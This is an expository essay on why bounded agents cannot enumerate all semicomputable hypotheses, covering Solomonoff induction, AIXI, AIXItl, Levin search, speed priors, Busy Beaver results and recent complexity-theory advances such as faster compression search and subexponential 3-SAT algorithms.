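# Hypothesis Generation by Bounded Agents, and Why Enumerating All Semicomputable Hypotheses Is Not Realistic

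## What AIXI enumerates and what enumeration costs

Hypothesis generation is the step at which a learner comes up with candidate explanations for what it observes. Most formal theories of learning begin after that step. Bayesian inference, for example, starts with a list of hypotheses and their probabilities and specifies how to update the probabilities as evidence comes in, but not how to draw up the list. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed listing every hypothesis that a computer could express. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter extended this idea from prediction to action in 2000 and called the resulting ideal agent AIXI.

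No computer can perform the calculation AIXI requires, but theorists still use it as a reference point. For instance, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats it as the upper bound of a formal measure of intelligence, which is the reward an agent can expect across all computable environments, with simpler environments counting for more. An agent with finite memory and time has to choose a small number of hypotheses to consider seriously. How much it loses by doing so depends on what it would have gained from full enumeration and how much memory and time that would have taken.

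### Hypotheses as programs

A hypothesis here is a rule that gives the probability of each next observation from the history so far. Solomonoff's framework represents such rules as programs for a Turing machine, the standard simplified model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a finite table of instructions. A universal Turing machine can imitate every other Turing machine. As Sunehag and Hutter (2011) explain in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, each machine T has a string of bits that, placed in front of T's own input, makes the universal machine behave as T would. Every program can therefore be written as a string of bits for a single universal machine U.

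Program length then serves as a measure of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes U output x. A string of a million ones has low complexity because a short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Switching from one universal machine to another changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two. That number can matter, because, as Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff Induction*, a suitable choice of machines can make the difference as large as one likes for any given string. K is also uncomputable. A search may find shorter and shorter programs for x, but it cannot in general prove that no shorter one exists.

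Many hypotheses involve chance, and the formalism handles them by feeding a machine random bits. Let ν(x) be the probability that a machine's output begins with the string x when fair coin tosses supply its input. If the machine always prints another bit after x, then ν(x0) + ν(x1) = ν(x). But some machines can print x and then run forever without printing anything more, which makes the sum smaller than ν(x) by the probability that the output ends at x. A semimeasure is a function that satisfies ν(x0) + ν(x1) ≤ ν(x) for every string x and gives the empty string a value of at most 1.

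A program can approximate ν(x) from below. It runs the machine on all inputs in parallel and adds 2^−n to a running total whenever an input of n bits has produced x. The total rises toward ν(x) and never exceeds it, but the program can never determine how much is missing, because an input that has printed nothing so far may still print x. Such quantities are called lower semicomputable, or semicomputable for short.

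Sterkenburg explains why the set of all hypotheses consists of semicomputable semimeasures rather than ordinary computable probability distributions. No program can list exactly the computable distributions, because it would have to exclude the machines that get stuck. A program can easily list all machines if it includes the ones that get stuck.

### The Solomonoff prior and AIXI's rule for choosing actions

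The Solomonoff prior M gives each string x the weight

M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x,

where ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. (Only minimal programs count. Once a program has produced x, longer programs that merely add bits to it contribute nothing further.) One extra bit of length halves a program's weight. An alternative definition, which *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) uses, adds up 2^−K(ν) · ν(x) over all semicomputable semimeasures ν, and it agrees with M up to a constant factor.

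The predicted probability that bit b follows x is M(xb)/M(x). Programs that contradict the data drop out of the sum, and the remaining programs keep their relative weights. No step resembles inventing a hypothesis, because the sum included every hypothesis from the start.

AIXI adds actions. In cycle k the agent takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. An environment is now a program q that reads actions and returns percepts. Write ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) for the total weight of the environments that answer the actions a₁…aₘ with exactly the percepts e₁…eₘ, where each such q contributes 2^−ℓ(q). Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, then defines the action in cycle k as

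aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) max(aₖ₊₁) Σ(eₖ₊₁) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) · ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ).

The brackets after each operator show which variable it ranges over, m is the last cycle the agent plans for, and everything before cycle k stays fixed at what actually happened. The formula is easiest to read from the right, starting with the part that adds up the rewards in one complete possible future and weights the total by ξ. Each Σ sums the results over the percepts the agent might receive, each max reflects the assumption that the agent will pick the best action available at that later point, and the arg max returns the first action of the best plan.

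Planning adds to the computation. With only two possible actions and two possible percepts, each further cycle of lookahead multiplies the number of futures by four, so looking 50 cycles ahead gives 4^50 futures, about 1.3 × 10^30. AIXI has to evaluate each of them under every program on its list.

### The error bound and the 100-bit example

In return for this extravagance comes a remarkable guarantee. Suppose that some computable distribution μ generates the data. Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the total expected squared error of M's predictions, added up over an infinite future, is finite. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, state the result as

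Σ(t) E Σ(b) (M(b | past) − μ(b | past))² < K(μ) ln 2 + O(1).

Here t runs over all time steps, b runs over the possible next symbols, E is the average over the data that μ would generate, and O(1) is a constant that does not depend on μ. Hutter gives the binary version with half the constant because he tracks the probability of only one of the two symbols. The total error is finite, so the errors must shrink to zero and M's predictions converge to the true probabilities.

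*Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows where the bound comes from in the deterministic case. Suppose the true hypothesis is a program of K bits that prints one fixed sequence. That program is in the sum that defines M, so M never gives the observed data a weight below 2^−K. This weight is the product of the probabilities m₁, m₂, … that M gave to each bit as it arrived, so the sum of −ln mₜ cannot exceed K ln 2. Because 1 − m is never larger than −ln m, the total probability that M places on wrong bits is also at most K ln 2.

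For a true hypothesis whose shortest program is 100 bits long, K ln 2 is about 69. A learner that always guesses the more likely bit makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence runs, because each wrong guess at least halves the product, and the product can halve no more than 100 times.

The bound limits the number of mistakes but not computing time, so a prediction that takes a second counts the same as one that takes longer than the age of the universe. Hutter acknowledges this when he describes sequence prediction as solved in a universal way, "ignoring computational issues".

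There are 2^100 strings of 100 bits, about 1.3 × 10^30, and each is a candidate program. A computer that tried a billion of them every second would need about 4 × 10^13 years, nearly three thousand times the age of the universe, even if every program halted immediately. The same computer could try every 40-bit string in about 18 minutes.

| Length of the true program | Bound on total error | Strings of that length | Time to try them all |
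|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 28 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 18 minutes |
| 60 bits | 42 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 37 years |
| 80 bits | 55 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38 million years |
| 100 bits | 69 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 4 × 10^13 years |

The error bound grows in proportion to program length, but the number of programs to enumerate doubles with every added bit. A computer a million times faster could therefore search programs only about 20 bits longer. Even 100 bits, about the information in twelve typed characters, is far less than most scientific models would need. Caps on program length and running time, as in Hutter's AIXItl and in Levin search, make the enumeration finite but don't stop the doubling. Whether any general method can avoid it is closely related to the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

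### The number of programs, the halting problem and running time

The figure of 4 × 10^13 years is based on the generous assumption that each program takes a billionth of a second. Real programs differ enormously in how long they run, and some never stop. Because of the halting problem, no general procedure can determine which ones will stop, so a learner waiting for a program to print its next bit cannot tell in general whether to keep waiting. The number of programs, the undecidability of halting and the running time of programs that do halt are separate obstacles, and a learner could overcome one and still fail on another.

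Research on the Busy Beaver problem separates the difficulty of listing machines from the difficulty of running them. For Turing machines with n states and two symbols, S(n) is the largest number of steps any machine takes before halting when started on a tape of zeros. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that S(5) is 47,176,870. There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines, roughly 2^44, and a computer listing a billion a second would finish in under five hours. Running the machines that halt is no great difficulty either, because each does so within about 47 million steps, which a modern computer simulates easily.

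The hard part was proving which machines never halt, which took an online collaboration of several hundred people two years. They cut the list to 181,385,789 machines that needed separate treatment, then wrote programs called deciders, each able to determine whether the machines in a large family halt. Because no decider can work for every machine, they had to keep inventing new ones, and 13 machines still required individual proofs. One of those enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10^51 steps, so nobody could have found out that it never halts by running it. Coq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the whole argument.

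Adding a sixth state makes running time an obstacle too. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* records a six-state machine, found in June 2025, that halts after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, where 10↑↑8 is a power tower of eight tens. No physical computer could simulate it step by step. Deciding whether a machine halts also gets harder. For a six-state machine called Antihydra, the answer depends on a problem resembling the Collatz conjecture, which concerns where a simple arithmetical rule leads when applied repeatedly. *At the Limits of Computability* (2026) describes an AI system, built on Google's Gemini, that finds shortcuts through the computations of such machines and proves the shortcuts correct, but the six-state classification remains incomplete because some machines are still unresolved.

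Among larger machines, Blanchard and colleagues cite one with 25 states that halts exactly if Goldbach's conjecture (that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) is false. They also cite a 748-state machine that searches for a contradiction in ZF, a standard set of axioms for mathematics. If ZF is consistent, it cannot prove the value of S(748). AIXI's list contains all these machines, and the exact value of its mixture depends on what each one eventually does.

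### How far from computable

Logicians use the arithmetical hierarchy to rank uncomputable problems. Computable problems are at the bottom, and each step up corresponds to giving a computer access to an oracle, an imaginary device that determines whether the machines one level below halt.

The grade of computability that matters most here is limit computability. A quantity is limit computable if some program produces an endless series of estimates that converges on the right value. One can stop the program at any time and read the latest estimate, but one cannot know, in general, whether it is close to the right value yet. Semicomputable quantities are a special case in which the estimates never decrease, so each is at least as accurate as the one before. For other limit computable quantities, the estimates can get worse for a while before they converge.

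In *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, Leike and Hutter (2015) place the parts of Solomonoff's theory on this scale. The prior M is semicomputable. Its predictions are ratios, M(xb)/M(x). Approximations of the numerator and denominator can only increase, but the resulting approximation of the ratio can rise or fall. The predictions are limit computable, and Leike and Hutter prove that they are not semicomputable from below or from above.

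Leike and Hutter's *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) shows that no version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine one picks, and that the standard version is not even limit computable. One cause is that when two actions have exactly equal expected reward, the estimates for them keep getting closer, but the agent can never confirm that they are equal. The other cause is the original definition of value over an infinite future, which counts rewards only in futures that never end. Because AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, an environment may stop producing percepts, and determining whether it goes on forever is harder than determining whether a program halts.

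Both causes can be remedied if the agent accepts any action whose value is within a small margin ε of the best and counts every reward received before an environment ends. With these changes, Leike and Hutter obtain a version of AIXI that is limit computable. They regard limit computability as the minimum for a useful ideal, arguing that a model no ordinary computer can even approach gives no guidance to practical research. This minimum is low because convergence has no computable deadline. If it had one, the quantity being approximated would be computable.

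### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 that no computable method can eventually detect every computable pattern. His argument was part of a critique of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a formal logic of induction. It means that no construction, however clever, can deliver a universal learner that a computer can run.

Sterkenburg gives a short version of the proof. Given any computable predictor, we can build, one bit at a time, a sequence that defeats it. At each step, we run the predictor on the sequence so far and choose a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, yet the predictor never gives the actual next bit a probability above one half, however long the sequence gets.

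The sequence that a predictor fails on is more complex than the predictor by at most a small constant, because a program that generates it needs little more than a copy of the predictor and a loop. For example, a learner that fits into 10,000 bits fails on some sequence with a complexity of about 10,000 bits.

Leike and Hutter use the same trick against agents to prove that AIXI is uncomputable. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's actions. Then a computable environment could simulate AIXI, give it zero reward as long as it acts as predicted, and give it full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI assigns this environment a positive prior weight w. As AIXI keeps receiving zero reward, its expected reward for continuing to act as predicted falls below w, while its expected reward for deviating stays at or above w. AIXI maximises expected reward, so it would deviate, which contradicts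 the assumption that the program computes its actions correctly.

Solomonoff's approach amounts to a reply to Putnam that keeps universality and gives up computability. A mixture of all computable distributions is not itself computable, as Putnam's argument implies. But a mixture of all semicomputable semimeasures is itself a semicomputable semimeasure, so that class contains a universal member.

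Sterkenburg doubts that this gains much. Anyone who wants an actual prediction must stop the approximation somewhere. If a computable rule says when to stop, the approximation and the rule together form a computable predictor, and Putnam's construction defeats it. If the rule is not computable, nobody can follow it. He adds that for any computable predictor, one can choose a universal machine and cut-offs under which it counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's ideal, so the advice to approximate the ideal rules out none of them. Fixing the universal machine in advance weakens this second objection. But the theory treats all universal machines alike, and, as Sterkenburg notes, a case for a particular one is hard to distinguish from a case for a particular inductive bias (a built-in preference for some hypotheses over others).

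The conflict is sharper in richer languages. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) considers learners that assign probabilities to sentences of arithmetic. Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir's influential 1982 framework gives every arithmetical truth probability 1. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can define the set of arithmetical truths, so these probabilities lie above every level of the arithmetical hierarchy. Mercier and colleagues base the probabilities on provability instead of truth, which brings them within the hierarchy, but they are still not computable.

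### The nonrealizable case

Every learner that can run therefore works with a restricted hypothesis class, the set of hypotheses it can represent and weigh. A learning problem is nonrealizable when the true environment is not in that class. As Leike and Hutter remark, Bayesian agents typically work well only if the truth is among their hypotheses. This is a weak assumption for AIXI because its class is so large, but for a bounded agent it is strong and usually false.

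The total error of a mixture over any class of hypotheses is at most ln(1/w), where w is the starting weight of the true hypothesis. Solomonoff's bound of K ln 2 is the special case w = 2^−K. If the true hypothesis is missing from the class, w is zero and ln(1/w) is infinite, so there is no guarantee. A learner that mixes over all 40-bit programs therefore has no such bound when the data come from the 100-bit program of the running example.

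A weaker guarantee holds even when the true hypothesis is not in the class. A predictor's log loss on each symbol is log₂(1/m) bits, where m is the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. Sterkenburg shows that, on any sequence, a mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any member of its class by at most log₂(1/w), where w is now that member's starting weight. For a class of 2^40 equally weighted hypotheses, the excess is at most 40 bits. But this bound is only relative to the best hypothesis in the class, which may itself predict poorly. If every hypothesis in the class is deterministic, the data may refute them all, leaving the mixture with no prediction.

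## Enumeration with limits on program length and running time

One way to make enumeration possible on a real computer is to try every program up to a maximum length and limit how long each one runs. The method goes back to a two-page paper on search problems that Leonid Levin published in 1973. Hutter and others later adapted it to agents and prediction.

### Levin search

Levin search applies to problems whose solutions are easy to check. Given a target x and a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly, the task is to find some y with g(y) = x. Factoring is an example, because multiplying the proposed factors quickly checks them. Looking for a deterministic hypothesis is similar, since a learner can run a candidate program and compare its output with the data.

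Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, explains Levin search by starting with only two algorithms. If we don't know which is faster on a given problem, we can run both in parallel, each at half speed, and stop as soon as one delivers a correct answer. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone. With infinitely many programs, equal shares are impossible, so Levin search gives a program p of length ℓ(p) the fraction 2^−ℓ(p) of the computing time. These fractions add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

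Suppose program p solves the problem in T steps, including the time to check its answer. Since p gets one step in every 2^ℓ(p), the search ends after at most 2^ℓ(p) · T steps, even if nobody knows beforehand which program p is.

An ordinary computer can run the search in phases. In phase i, it runs every program p of length ℓ(p) ≤ i for 2^(i−ℓ(p)) steps. In the next phase, it restarts each of these programs from the beginning and runs it for twice as many steps. Restarting slows the search by at most a factor of four, according to *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002).

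For a small example, take the problem of finding a factor of 91 other than 1 and 91, and a toy language with only three programs:

- Program A, written 0, loops forever.
- Program B, written 10, proposes the factor 3. Running it and finding that 3 does not divide 91 takes 5 steps.
- Program C, written 110, proposes the factor 7. Running it and confirming the answer takes 12 steps.

| Phase | Steps for A | Steps for B | Steps for C | Total so far |
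|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | – | – | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | – | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 5 (wrong answer) | 4 | 50 |
| 6 | 32 | 5 (wrong answer) | 8 | 95 |
| 7 | 64 | 5 (wrong answer) | 12 (right answer) | 176 |

Run alone, C would have needed 12 steps. With a steady one-eighth share of the time, it would have finished after 96 total steps, and the restarts raise this to 176.

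The search spends only a limited share of its time on A, so it never has to establish that A runs forever. Levin search therefore avoids the halting problem, and slow programs cannot delay fast ones for long. The number of programs remains an obstacle. Finding the 100-bit hypothesis of the running example would take about 2^100 times as long as running it once.

Levin complexity, a computable variant of Kolmogorov complexity, uses the same trade-off between length and time. The Levin complexity Kt(x) is the smallest value of ℓ(p) + log₂ t among programs p that print x in t steps. It is roughly the logarithm of the time Levin search takes to find x.

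The need for a quick check rules out many problems. Hutter names reinforcement learning (learning to act from rewards) as one example. An agent can check whether a program reproduces its past observations, but it has no quick way to check that an action is the best one available.

### AIXItl

Hutter's AIXItl is a computable agent related to AIXI, with a time limit t and a length limit l. It is often summarized as AIXI with its hypotheses restricted to environment programs of at most l bits that run within t steps. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (Katayama, 2018) also describes l as a limit on the length of the environment's description.

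Hutter considered an agent that would mix over all short, fast environment programs, but he rejected the design. The agent would still have to work through every possible future up to its planning horizon. Its performance guarantee would cover only comparisons with other agents that plan by brute force, and Hutter points out that a chess program that plans this way in a reasonable time plays very poorly.

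AIXItl instead enumerates policies, which are programs that take the history so far and return an action. A policy might contain a model of the environment, a list of fixed responses or a chess engine. The limits l and t apply to each policy, and AIXItl itself keeps no list of environments.

To choose among the policies, Hutter requires each one to output, along with its action, a number w that estimates the total reward it will collect from then on. Selecting on the highest w alone would favor a policy that prints an enormous number every time, so AIXItl admits a policy only if there is a proof that w never exceeds V, the policy's expected future reward under the full universal mixture ξ.

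V is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it from below. A policy can run some environment programs for a while, add up the weighted reward found so far and report the total. Because rewards in this construction are never negative, the environments it has not examined can only add to that total, so the report never exceeds the true value. The definition of a good policy therefore still includes all semicomputable environments, even though no policy can examine them all.

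The algorithm has a set-up stage (steps 1 and 2) and a cycle that repeats for as long as the agent runs:

1. Write out every string of a fixed length, lP bits, and keep each policy for which one of the strings is a valid proof that its estimates never exceed V.
2. Discard policies longer than l bits.
3. Run every remaining policy on the history for at most t steps, and set w to zero for any that has not finished.
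4. Take the action of the policy with the highest w.
5. Receive the next percept and return to step 3.

Set-up takes on the order of lP² · 2^lP steps, because there are 2^lP strings to check and each takes about lP² steps. Each later cycle takes on the order of 2^l · t steps. If l is 40 bits and each policy may run for one second, a single action could take about 35,000 years on one processor. Set-up is normally far slower, since a proof about a policy tends to be much longer than the policy. Even if proofs were limited to 1,000 bits, about the length of a long sentence, set-up would require checking about 10^301 strings.

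Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any policy within the limits on length, time and proof. The result compares provable estimates, not rewards received. A policy that acts well has no influence if it does not also produce a high estimate, or if its estimates are sound but have no proof of lP bits or fewer. Hutter adds that the winning policy can change from one cycle to the next, so a policy may have to continue from a situation that another policy created.

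Katayama's alternative restricts the programming language instead of program length. In certain languages, such as typed lambda calculi, every program terminates, so no time limit is necessary. Katayama shows that an agent can then compute the value of each action to any number of digits, but not that it can do so quickly. Exact ties between actions remain a problem, as they are for AIXI, but small random changes to the prior weights make them infinitely unlikely. Putnam's argument also still applies. Because the agent is computable, some computable environments must lie outside its language.

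### An AIXItl inside its environment

Hutter's theorem treats the agent as separate from its environment, sending actions through one channel and receiving percepts through another. A physical computer also gives off heat, and other agents may be able to inspect its memory. In such cases, an AIXItl agent can lose to much simpler programs.

In a hypothetical repeated game, two players get 2 points each per round if both cooperate. The first player could get 3 points by exploiting the second, but working out how requires a long computation that warms up its hardware. The second player has a thermometer and refuses to cooperate with a warm machine, in which case both get 1 point. A trivial program that always cooperates gets 2 points a round. AIXItl runs all its policies in every cycle, whatever they recommend, so its hardware is always warm and it gets only 1 point a round.

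In another version, which concerns commitment, a trading partner offers a valuable exchange to any machine whose memory visibly contains a simple program that will complete the trade. AIXItl controls its output but not its program, so it cannot meet the condition, however long it trains.

These examples do not contradict the theorem, because they violate its assumptions. One answer is that the simple programs win only because their designers already knew the game. A general learner that was free to rewrite itself would probably break itself before it had learned the rules. People would also fail if a trade depended on the exact state of their neurons. Another answer is to extend the set of actions. For example, letting AIXItl install a temporary program that later restores the original from a backup would deal with the commitment game. The heat game is harder to fix this way, because the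 agent would need to be able to stop evaluating its policies, and AIXItl consists of that evaluation.

Some theorists have looked for a definition of intelligence that includes the agent's hardware from the start. Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, propose a measure of intelligence for agents that the environment computes, constrains and can modify. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) treats the problem within Hutter's framework.

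JAIXI, a variant of AIXI, uses hypotheses about actions and percepts together, so it can represent a dependence between its own policy and its environment. This matters when, for example, it plays against a copy of itself. But *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that JAIXI fails to learn some adversarially chosen sequences. JAIXI is also probably not semicomputable, so its interaction with an environment may not be among its own hypotheses, which would make the problem nonrealizable again.

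### The speed prior

A fixed time limit treats a program that just meets it the same as one that finishes at once, and excludes a program that just misses it. Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, proposed in 2002, has no such cut-off and gives a program less weight the longer it runs. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proved the first general results on how well this works. They studied Schmidhuber's prior, S_Fast, and a variant of their own, S_Kt. If t(p, x) is the number of steps that program p takes to print x, the two priors change Solomonoff's weight of 2^−ℓ(p) as follows:

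S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x)

S_Fast(x) ≈ Σ 2^−2ℓ(p) / t(p, x),

where each sum runs over the programs that print x and the last formula holds up to a constant factor. Under S_Kt, doubling a program's running time costs as much weight as adding one bit to its length. S_Fast penalises length twice as heavily. Schmidhuber defined it through the phases of Levin search, where a longer program both starts with less weight and has to wait for a later phase, which counts for less.

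The argument behind Solomonoff's error bound also works for S_Kt when the data are deterministic. If p is the true program, the weight of the data x is always at least 2^−ℓ(p) / t(p, x), so a learner that always guesses the more likely bit makes at most ℓ(p) + log₂ t(p, x) mistakes. For a 100-bit program that takes a trillion steps to print the data, the limit is about 140 mistakes, compared with 100 without the penalty for running time. If the running time is polynomial in the number of symbols n, the number of mistakes grows no faster than log n.

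Filan and colleagues extend the result to random data whose true probabilities a program can estimate to within a constant factor in polynomial time. Let L be the expected loss, over n symbols, of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. The learner's expected loss exceeds L by at most 2D + 2√(LD), where D grows in proportion to log n. The proof does not work for S_Fast, because squaring the 2^−ℓ(p) weakens the bound so much that it allows a constant rate of error. They leave open whether S_Fast predicts random data well.

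| | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on data from a polynomial-time program | order log n | order log n |
| Useful bound for random data | yes, if the probabilities are easy to estimate | none proved |
| Time to approximate, any data | at most doubly exponential in n | at most exponential in n |
| Time to approximate, data from a polynomial-time program | at most exponential | polynomial |

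No polynomial-time program can approximate either prior on all data. The proof uses Putnam's construction. If such a program existed, we could use it to compute, in polynomial time, a sequence on which its predictions were wrong at every step. But the error bound allows only about log n mistakes in n steps on such a sequence.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk kept prediction within polynomial time by fixing in advance a polynomial limit on the hypotheses' running time. The resulting predictor is efficient, but it has no guarantee for hypotheses that need a higher polynomial. S_Kt covers hypotheses with any polynomial running time, but it takes longer than any polynomial to compute.

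The polynomial time for S_Fast is the most encouraging entry in the table, but the step count derived in the proof also includes a factor of 2^(2ℓ(p)). The classification omits this factor because it does not depend on n. For a 100-bit program, the factor is about 10^60.

### Optimality up to a constant factor

Computer scientists usually measure an algorithm by how its running time grows with problem size, ignoring constant factors. By that measure, Levin search is optimal. If the best program p needs f(n) steps for a problem of size n, the search needs at most a constant times f(n), because the factor 2^ℓ(p) stays the same as n grows.

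Suppose that the best program is 100 bits long and takes n² steps, while trying every possible answer takes 2^n steps. Levin search takes about 2^100 · n² steps, so it becomes faster than trying every answer only when n reaches 114. At that size both methods need more than 10^34 steps, which would take a computer performing a billion steps a second over 10^17 years. Levin search is therefore slower on every problem that either method could solve in practice, even though it is called optimal.

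Hutter discusses an even more extreme case, an algorithm called SIMPLE. It puts all programs in a numbered list, runs the first on every second step, the second on every second step that remains, and so on. Program number k therefore gets 2^−k of the steps. There are about 2^100 programs of up to 100 bits, so a 100-bit program could take 2^(2^100) times its normal running time to finish. SIMPLE is still within a constant factor of Levin search's running time on all problems, because Levin search is itself a program on the list and gets a fixed share of the steps.

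Hutter then reduces the multiplicative factor to 5. His algorithm looks for proofs that some program solves the problem within a stated time, and mostly runs the program with the shortest proven time. The remaining running time is mostly an additive constant that doubles with each additional bit of proof length. He calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and offers the paper as another warning about notation that hides them. *The New AI* also acknowledges that either kind of constant may make universal search infeasible in practice.

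A contributor to *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*, a set of mailing-list posts on Hutter's website, replied that the exponent could be small enough for human-level AI on ordinary hardware. The post gives no calculation, and with a computation time of 2^l · t per action, the exponent would have to be very small.

A better defence is that these results set a standard for practical methods to approximate. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* credits Levin search with inspiring practical methods that search a limited space with only a small slowdown, and Hutter, in *Universal Artificial Intelligence*, lists applications to mazes, the Towers of Hanoi puzzle and robotics. The theorem is also useful in pure theory. If someone proved that every problem with quickly checkable solutions can be solved quickly, but gave no algorithm, Levin search would supply one.

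However, AIXI's usefulness as a standard for agents depends heavily on the choice of universal machine. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that an unlucky choice can make AIXI misbehave drastically. It also proves that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one. Pareto optimality is therefore no reason to prefer AIXI.

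The dependence on a language can be useful in program search. Computing time can be divided according to any probabilities P(p), not only 2^−ℓ(p), and the slowdown is then 1/P(p). A language in which the 100-bit solution takes only 20 bits reduces the slowdown from about 10^30 to about a million. Practical versions of Levin search rely on such gains, which they get by using a well-chosen language, reusing parts of earlier solutions, or adjusting P as the learner solves more problems.

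## Whether brute-force search can be avoided

Levin search gets no guidance from the data until some program reproduces them exactly. By contrast, a statistician fitting a straight line to measurements can find the best of infinitely many lines with a short calculation on the data. If a similar calculation existed for programs, a learner could find a good hypothesis without trying exponentially many candidates. Complexity theorists do not know whether one exists, but they do know that the answer is closely tied to whether secure cryptography is possible.

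### Finding a short program

The time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x within t steps. (Levin's Kt, despite the similar symbol, has no fixed time limit.) Unlike K, it is computable, because a computer can run every program for t steps, shortest first, until one prints x. If that program is 100 bits long, the search takes about 2^100 · t steps.

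Checking a proposed program takes only t steps, so the search is an NP problem. NP problems are those whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time, which is time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. P is the class of problems that a computer can also solve in polynomial time.

If P equals NP, a learner can find the 100-bit program one bit at a time. It first asks whether any 100-bit program that begins with 0 prints the data within t steps. The answer settles the first bit, a similar question settles the second, and 100 questions produce the whole program. Each question is an NP problem, so each would have a polynomial-time algorithm. But nobody has proved or disproved that P equals NP.

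### A smaller exponent

Even for hard problems, researchers can usually find a method a little better than exhaustive search. Compression problems, which ask for the shortest description of some data, are among the few exceptions, according to Quanta Magazine (2024). For one of them, finding the smallest circuit that computes a given function, mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that exhaustive search was unavoidable.

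Hirahara, Ilango and Williams (2023), in *Beating Brute Force for Compression Problems*, refuted a version of that conjecture. They proved that circuits with about 2^(4ℓ/5) · poly(t) gates can find an ℓ-bit program that prints the data within t steps, whenever one exists. Brute force takes about 2^ℓ · t steps. For the 100-bit example, the exponential factor falls from 2^100 to 2^80, a reduction by a factor of about a million. At a billion operations a second, 2^80 operations still take 38 million years.

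The method adapts a technique that cryptographers use to find an input that gives a particular output. Here the function f maps each program to its output. The method builds each chain by starting from a string and applying f repeatedly, and it stores only the chain's first and last strings. To find a program that outputs x, it applies f repeatedly to x until the result matches a stored last string, then replays that chain from its first string. The string just before x in the chain is a program that outputs x. A table of these chains is much smaller than a list of every program with its output.

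Amos Fiat and Moni Naor showed how to do this for any function whose inputs and outputs are equally long, with a table size and a search time of about 2^(3ℓ/4) each. Data are usually much longer than the program behind them, so Hirahara and colleagues first shorten the output with a hash function. Circuits also cannot look up single table entries efficiently, and working around this raises the exponent from 3/4 to 4/5.

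The saving does not include the work of filling the tables, because the theorem guarantees a suitable circuit for each problem size with the tables already built in. The usual way of filling them takes about as long as one brute-force search, so a learner would gain only if it used the same tables for many data sets.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Until October 2026, the usual evidence that some searches must take exponential time came from 3-SAT. A 3-SAT problem is a list of conditions such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies them all. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for n variables, where c is some constant above zero.

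OpenAI and Anthropic both used AI systems to disprove the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of its algorithm on October 16 without human input. The Lean proof checker has verified both companies' proofs. Cook (2026) reported a simpler refutation a month later in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

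The new algorithms take subexponential time, which means that the exponent grows more slowly than n. It need not mean polynomial time. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives OpenAI's bound on his blog, in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), as 2 to the power of

O(n · log log n / √(log n)),

times a polynomial factor. Suppose that the constant hidden in the O is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2. At 65,536 variables, the exponent is exactly n, so the bound is no better than trying every assignment. It drops to half of n only when n reaches 2^256, roughly 10^77. An algorithm that took n² steps would need only 2^32 steps for 65,536 variables.

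A learner could in principle translate program search into 3-SAT, but it would lose the advantage by doing so. The formula needs variables for every step of the computation, not just for the program, so a 100-bit program that runs for a million steps becomes a formula with at least a million variables. The exponent in the new bound is then close to a million, while brute force takes only about 2^120 steps (2^100 programs times a million steps each).

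A more direct approach has the same problem. Fortnow reports Bernardo Subercaseaux's observation that the new algorithm slightly speeds up the simulation of any machine that guesses an answer and checks it within T steps. A machine that guesses a program and runs it is one example. But the algorithm reduces an exponent proportional to T, which includes the program's running time, whereas the brute-force exponent depends mainly on the program's length. The program has to print the data, so its running time is at least the length of the data. The new algorithm could therefore beat brute force only when the data are hardly longer than the program, and then there is little pattern to learn.

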